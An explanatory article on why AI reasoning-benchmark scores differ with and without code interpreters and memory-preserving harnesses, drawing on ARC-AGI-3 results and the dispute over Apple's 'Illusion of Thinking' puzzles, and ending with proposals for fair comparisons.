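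When Astra played without a code sandbox, it kept its model of the game in notes. It invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stands for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. It scored 62.7% on the semi-private games this way, or 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Notes can therefore serve as a precise world model, although only a program can run a search or a replay by itself.

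Leaving the choice to the model may also be cheaper. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, built its own agent on PRO-LONG. It cites a finding that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another world-model harness, at similar scores. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts for the 25 games, about 29 per game.

### From public games to unfamiliar ones

A score of 100% on the public games is weaker evidence than it sounds. ARC Prize designed the private games to be harder and to have different mechanics. It also points out that a program can score 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves. Even developers who never write down a solution can study the public games while they design their prompts.

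The contest uses games that entrants can't see, and The Duck's first place at the June milestone shows that an agent that writes code can compete with other designs on them. But the contest's hardware limits rule out the large commercial models, so its results can't be compared directly with the scores above. The third-placed entrant at that milestone found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

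Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on two other benchmarks with GPT-6 Astra. One of them, DiG-bench, consists of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player asks whether certain strings of letters are acceptable and then has to classify new ones in a quiz. The agent first found that "a" was acceptable and wrote a program for the rule that a string must end in "a". The game rejected "ba", so the agent changed the rule to require an "a" at both ends. The game then accepted "ac", and the agent switched to the rule that a string needs more a's than b's. After testing this rule with "baa", "abba" and "cad", it classified all eight strings in the quiz correctly.

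Over three runs at medium effort, Schema won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public DiG-bench games, compared with 8.7 for the benchmark's basic harness. At maximum effort, when the model reasoned for longer, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0, so Schema's lead shrank from 10.6 games to 2.3.

MazeBench is a three-dimensional world with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, Schema had collected 30 gems and the same model in Codex had collected 23, using a similar number of tokens. Each was run only once, but the example shows how a program can preserve knowledge over a long time. Around action 2,630, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends, and added the rule to its program. Almost 25,000 actions later, it reached a new room with an ice maze. By then, the software had replaced the older conversation with a summary at least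 35 times. The agent added the room's layout to the program without changing the movement rules. An A* search then found a 38-action route to the gem, and every action had the predicted result.

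## Why scores with and without tools differ

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on some simple puzzles once the puzzles get large enough. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, when a short program could have printed them all. A similar dispute followed in 2026 over the ARC-AGI-3 games, but there the models mainly lacked memory. The test setups behind published scores often differ in both memory and access to a code interpreter, so the gap between two scores rarely measures what the interpreter alone adds.

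### Apple's growing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. In the third, Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, and they can only slide or jump forwards. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

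The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and none had tools. They had to write out the full list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. Any valid solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, and let Claude and R1 write up to 64,000 tokens.

In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that size, the models also started to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving skills that hold up on harder versions of a puzzle.

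### Thousands of moves from a short program

Moving a tower of n disks takes three stages. The player moves the upper n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the other disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1

With M(1) = 1, this gives 3 moves for two disks, 7 for three, and 2ⁿ − 1 in general. A program can follow the same three stages:

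```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0: return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The next table shows how much a model has to write without the program. It uses the estimate of ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The last column assumes the model has a 99.9% probability of getting each move right.

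| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi stays the same length for any number of disks. Asking a model for the program tests whether it can state the rule, while asking for the moves tests whether it can apply the rule thousands of times without a mistake.

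As in the Sokoban corridors, small errors add up, so accuracy can collapse even if the model's error rate per step stays constant. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning breaks down at a particular problem size.

Still, a constant error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If errors were random, the first should come at about the same point in both. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from R1's choice of tokens, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

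### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to 12 disks but not 13. Some models also stopped early and explained that the pattern continues. The limit can explain failures on the largest towers, which Shojaee and colleagues removed when they revised their paper. But it can't explain failures on eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens.

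Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models stop before the limit to keep their answers short. That doesn't fit most of the failures either. With eight disks, the models typically made a wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves instead of stopping.

His criticism of River Crossing was more damaging. Apple used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, but the puzzle has no solution with that boat and six or more pairs of actors and agents. The grader marked every answer wrong, including any that correctly called the task impossible. The revised paper leaves out these cases. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that needs only 11 crossings.

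Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The plan takes about 200 crossings but is very repetitive, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few routes are safe. So the length of a plan is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

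In the Tower of Hanoi test, the model gave only a few moves at a time and received the current position before each request. This removed the limit on output, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. The method may add a different difficulty, because the model has to work out how far it has got at each restart. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, having trouble from four disks onward and often moving the same disks back and forth.

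Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. The puzzle is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so a correct function may show only that the model remembers the solution.

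Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, call the collapse an "agentic gap", meaning that it comes more from a ban on tools than from a limit of reasoning. Testing this requires running the same models on the same puzzles with an interpreter.

### The same puzzles with Python

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) did this with Program of Thoughts, using two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and their reasoning versions. The table shows how many of five attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at each size.

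| Puzzle | Moves written in text | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 to 13 disks | 0 | 5 |
| Blocksworld, 5 blocks | 4 | 5 |
| Blocksworld, 7 to 13 blocks | 0 | 5 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 | 4 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 to 13 of each colour | 0 | 0 |

Two other conditions help explain the jump in scores on the larger towers. In one, the model wrote a program and then worked through it in text. In the other, it could spread its answer over five rounds and keep notes between them. R1 solved no tower of nine or more disks in either condition. Neither writing code nor having extra room to write was enough, so the jump came from having Python execute the program.

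The choice of model still mattered with Python. All four models solved every tower with it, but on Blocksworld R1 succeeded in all five attempts and DeepSeek-V3 in only one. The Blocksworld program is a less standard exercise, and R1, which reasoned first, was much better at writing it.

The study's results on the other two puzzles have problems. In Checker Jumping, three checkers of each colour have only 7 × 20 = 140 possible arrangements on the board, so a breadth-first search would find the solution almost immediately. The zero score is more likely due to faulty programs or a misread output format, which makes it weak support for Song and colleagues' conclusion that some tasks remain out of reach even with tools. In River Crossing, they report that R1 succeeded in four of five attempts with 7 to 13 pairs. That is impossible with the boat size they say they used, so either the boat was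 larger or the plan checker accepted invalid plans. This also casts some doubt on the result for five pairs.

### Failing with the algorithm in the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues' strongest remaining evidence comes from a test in which they gave the models the algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained a recursive procedure much like the program above, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. The researchers had expected the models to do better, since finding a solution should take more work than carrying out a known one.

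This result suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out the steps of the procedure, which an interpreter does for them. Neither the output limit nor a lack of knowledge can account for the result. If the models already knew the procedure, as their correct programs suggest, the text added little.

Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping to see whether Hanoi was a special case. This second test is less convincing because the procedure they supplied has no rule for choosing the right move. It tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to write out the whole search, so the prompt didn't reduce the task to simple execution.

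*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that on tasks requiring an exact chain of steps, leading models struggle beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps. That can't be a general limit, because strong models have written much longer valid plans without tools. The threshold probably depends on how much the model has to keep track of at each step. Apple's thresholds describe models from early 2025 and don't establish limits for current ones.

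### Remembering earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3

In the Apple dispute, the tool in question was an interpreter. On ARC-AGI-3, researchers could raise scores dramatically without one.

When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, it tested models with a very simple harness, and scores were very low. The prompt told the model to try to win a game and asked for one action at a time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to see what had gone wrong, and this analysis inspired OpenAI to examine its own newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

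OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two features of the harness that made it hard for the model to learn from experience. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than about 42 frames fit.

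OpenAI changed both features. It kept the private reasoning in the conversation, and when the conversation grew too long, it used "compaction", which replaces the older part with a summary. It did not add a code tool. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

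The model presumably needed less text because it no longer had to rediscover the rules before each move. OpenAI reports that adding compaction improved on retained reasoning alone but gives no separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each.

Coding agents that used the same model scored much higher on the same games, from 62% for an ordinary Codex agent to 98% or more for the best specialised ones. Codex retains reasoning and compacts old context, as did the setup that scored 38%, so the 24-point gap between them is the closest available estimate of what tools added. The estimate is rough because Codex also lets the model keep files and comes with its own prompts.

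### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same interface and lets the model write notes that carry over to later turns. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features offered by the model's developer, which for Astra were again retained reasoning and compaction. Neither harness let the model run code. The table shows the score on the 55 semi-private games and the run's cost at each level of reasoning effort.

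| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harness affected scores far more than the effort setting did. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other, and the lowest was 34 points above the highest score with the Standard harness.

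The score rose by more than 61 points even in the row for no reasoning. There should be little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model writes more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that reasoning privately, where it is lost after the move. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation.

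Astra's notes in the Standard harness show how it coped with limited memory. Its shorthand covered more than sequences of changes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize also gives these examples:

- `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` describes a situation. It records the level, how far a part has rotated, and the lengths of coloured mechanisms.
- `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` lists controls. To carry out each operation, the player clicks on the cell with those coordinates.
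- `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` records the time, the player's position, the fact that it is carrying nothing, and its direction.

Together, the notes cover the state, the available actions and the plan, which make up much of a planning problem. ARC Prize has seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

With its memory intact, Astra also played efficiently. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model this strong can therefore get a near-perfect score on these games without an interpreter.

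Newer models have narrowed the gap between the harnesses. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter. Faisal also notes that the perfect score came only with a provider adapter. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), gives Claude Fable 5.2's Standard score as 79%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with the Provider Adapter. If so, Fable leads by almost nine points with the Standard harness but trails by about two when each model uses its developer's own memory features.

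### What each kind of test measures

ARC Prize wants to compare models with each other and with people who see a game for the first time. The people it tested had no code interpreter or scratchpad, so it regards a coding agent's score as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A minimal common interface also keeps human engineering out of the comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a truly general system should not need help built for a particular task, and ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to become part of the models.

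ARC Prize's main example is a harness from Duke University that lets the model use Python to search its record of past actions. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. But the researchers had built the harness for three other games, so the example supports only the weaker conclusion that the gains carry over unevenly.

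Shojaee and colleagues defend tool-free tests by comparing them to a maths exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method, so software that produces the answer would defeat the purpose. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that models reasoned less coherently as they called the interpreter more often, and that a correct final answer could hide the flaws.

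OpenAI argues that no test measures a model in isolation, because someone must choose the settings and the software around it. Discarding the model's reasoning after every move is one such choice. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve it, so a test that discards it measures a setup that few people use.

OpenAI has the better case on memory. The comparison with people is a good reason to withhold an interpreter, but the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness lets the model write down whatever it needs, and that a future general AI should manage under those conditions.

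The two sides are closer than this suggests. As the website Noqta reports, Chollet objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them, since they answer different questions:

| Test | What the model can use | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's puzzles | Its own text | Can it carry out a long procedure without a mistake? |
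| Standard harness | Notes that it chooses to keep | How do models compare under the same minimal conditions? |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning and a compacted history | How well does it learn with the memory it normally has? |
| Coding agent | Also code, files and often special prompts | What can the whole system achieve? |

DeepSeek-R1 failed to write out the moves for nine disks but succeeded in writing a program for them. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests measure different abilities. They are misleading only when someone uses the result of one test to judge the ability measured by the other.

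### Other reasons why scores differ

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the model's 99.9% score in the opening summary. Many reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW had made the same comparison, and later explained the problem in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

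Scores also depend on which games the researchers use. With the same ARC Prize harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The technical report from spring 2026 describes the public games as materially easier, which fits Sol's results, but ARC Prize's later testing policy calls them harder and states that scores should be higher on the semi-private set. The gap between a coding agent's score on public games and a model's official score on semi-private ones may therefore reflect the choice of games as well as the tools.

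Scores can also differ because ARC Prize runs each test once, whereas developers may run a system several times and publish the best result. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points above the average. Choosing the best setting has a similar effect. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six scores, and TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. These effects hardly matter for a gap of 37 points, but they could easily decide a comparison between two agents that both score above 95%.

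Token use can differ in either direction. The better coding agents usually used more tokens than the others. But in ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer total tokens than the Standard harness and was about 3.7 times as fast. These figures cover only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, so they probably reflect the easier games. There would be 480 combinations if Astra played all 80 public and semi-private games at every level.

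Limits on actions also affect scores. According to the technical report, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible because a level that takes that long earns at most 4%. But a model stopped on the second level also cannot play the later ones, which count for more. A harness without this limit could give the same model a higher score.

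Developers may also tune a harness on the games they use to test it. If they prompt the model to look for an energy bar because several public games have one, the score reflects what they learned from those games. ARC Prize therefore never reports scores on public games on its official leaderboard.

Training can give a model similar help, and the effect is harder for outsiders to see. ARC Prize's technical report describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like those in the static ARC tests, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning, repeating the process to produce millions of examples. The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case of prior exposure, because the complete solution is widely available. A model that has memorised the program will gain a lot from an interpreter, but that gain is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar puzzle.

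ARC Prize's policy is to leave code execution off and to state any exception in the public configuration files. The policy also covers the static puzzles, so GPT-6.2 Astra very probably scored its 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 without an interpreter.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To measure what code adds, researchers would have to test the same model with and without a code interpreter, keeping the puzzles, instructions and memory the same. For the interactive games, they would ideally test the model with and without code, both with retained memory and without it. The published Astra results on semi-private games cover only the two combinations without code.

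The versions with and without tools should also have the same reasoning effort and limits on actions. Equal token limits are harder to justify, because saving tokens is one of the main benefits of running code. Testing both versions at several token budgets and reporting the score at each would be more informative. Researchers should decide in advance how many runs to make, and publish the results of all of them.

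The tasks should be new to the model and to the people who build the harness, and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Astra already scores 99.9% on the semi-private games without code, so an interpreter could reduce the number of actions or the cost there but could hardly raise the score.

In puzzles like Apple's, the same simulator should check the final moves whether the model wrote them itself or Python printed them. A third condition, in which the model writes a program and traces its steps in text, would separate the benefit of writing code from the benefit of running it. Song and colleagues included such a condition. Their design would be close to a fair test if it used new puzzles and a correct checker.
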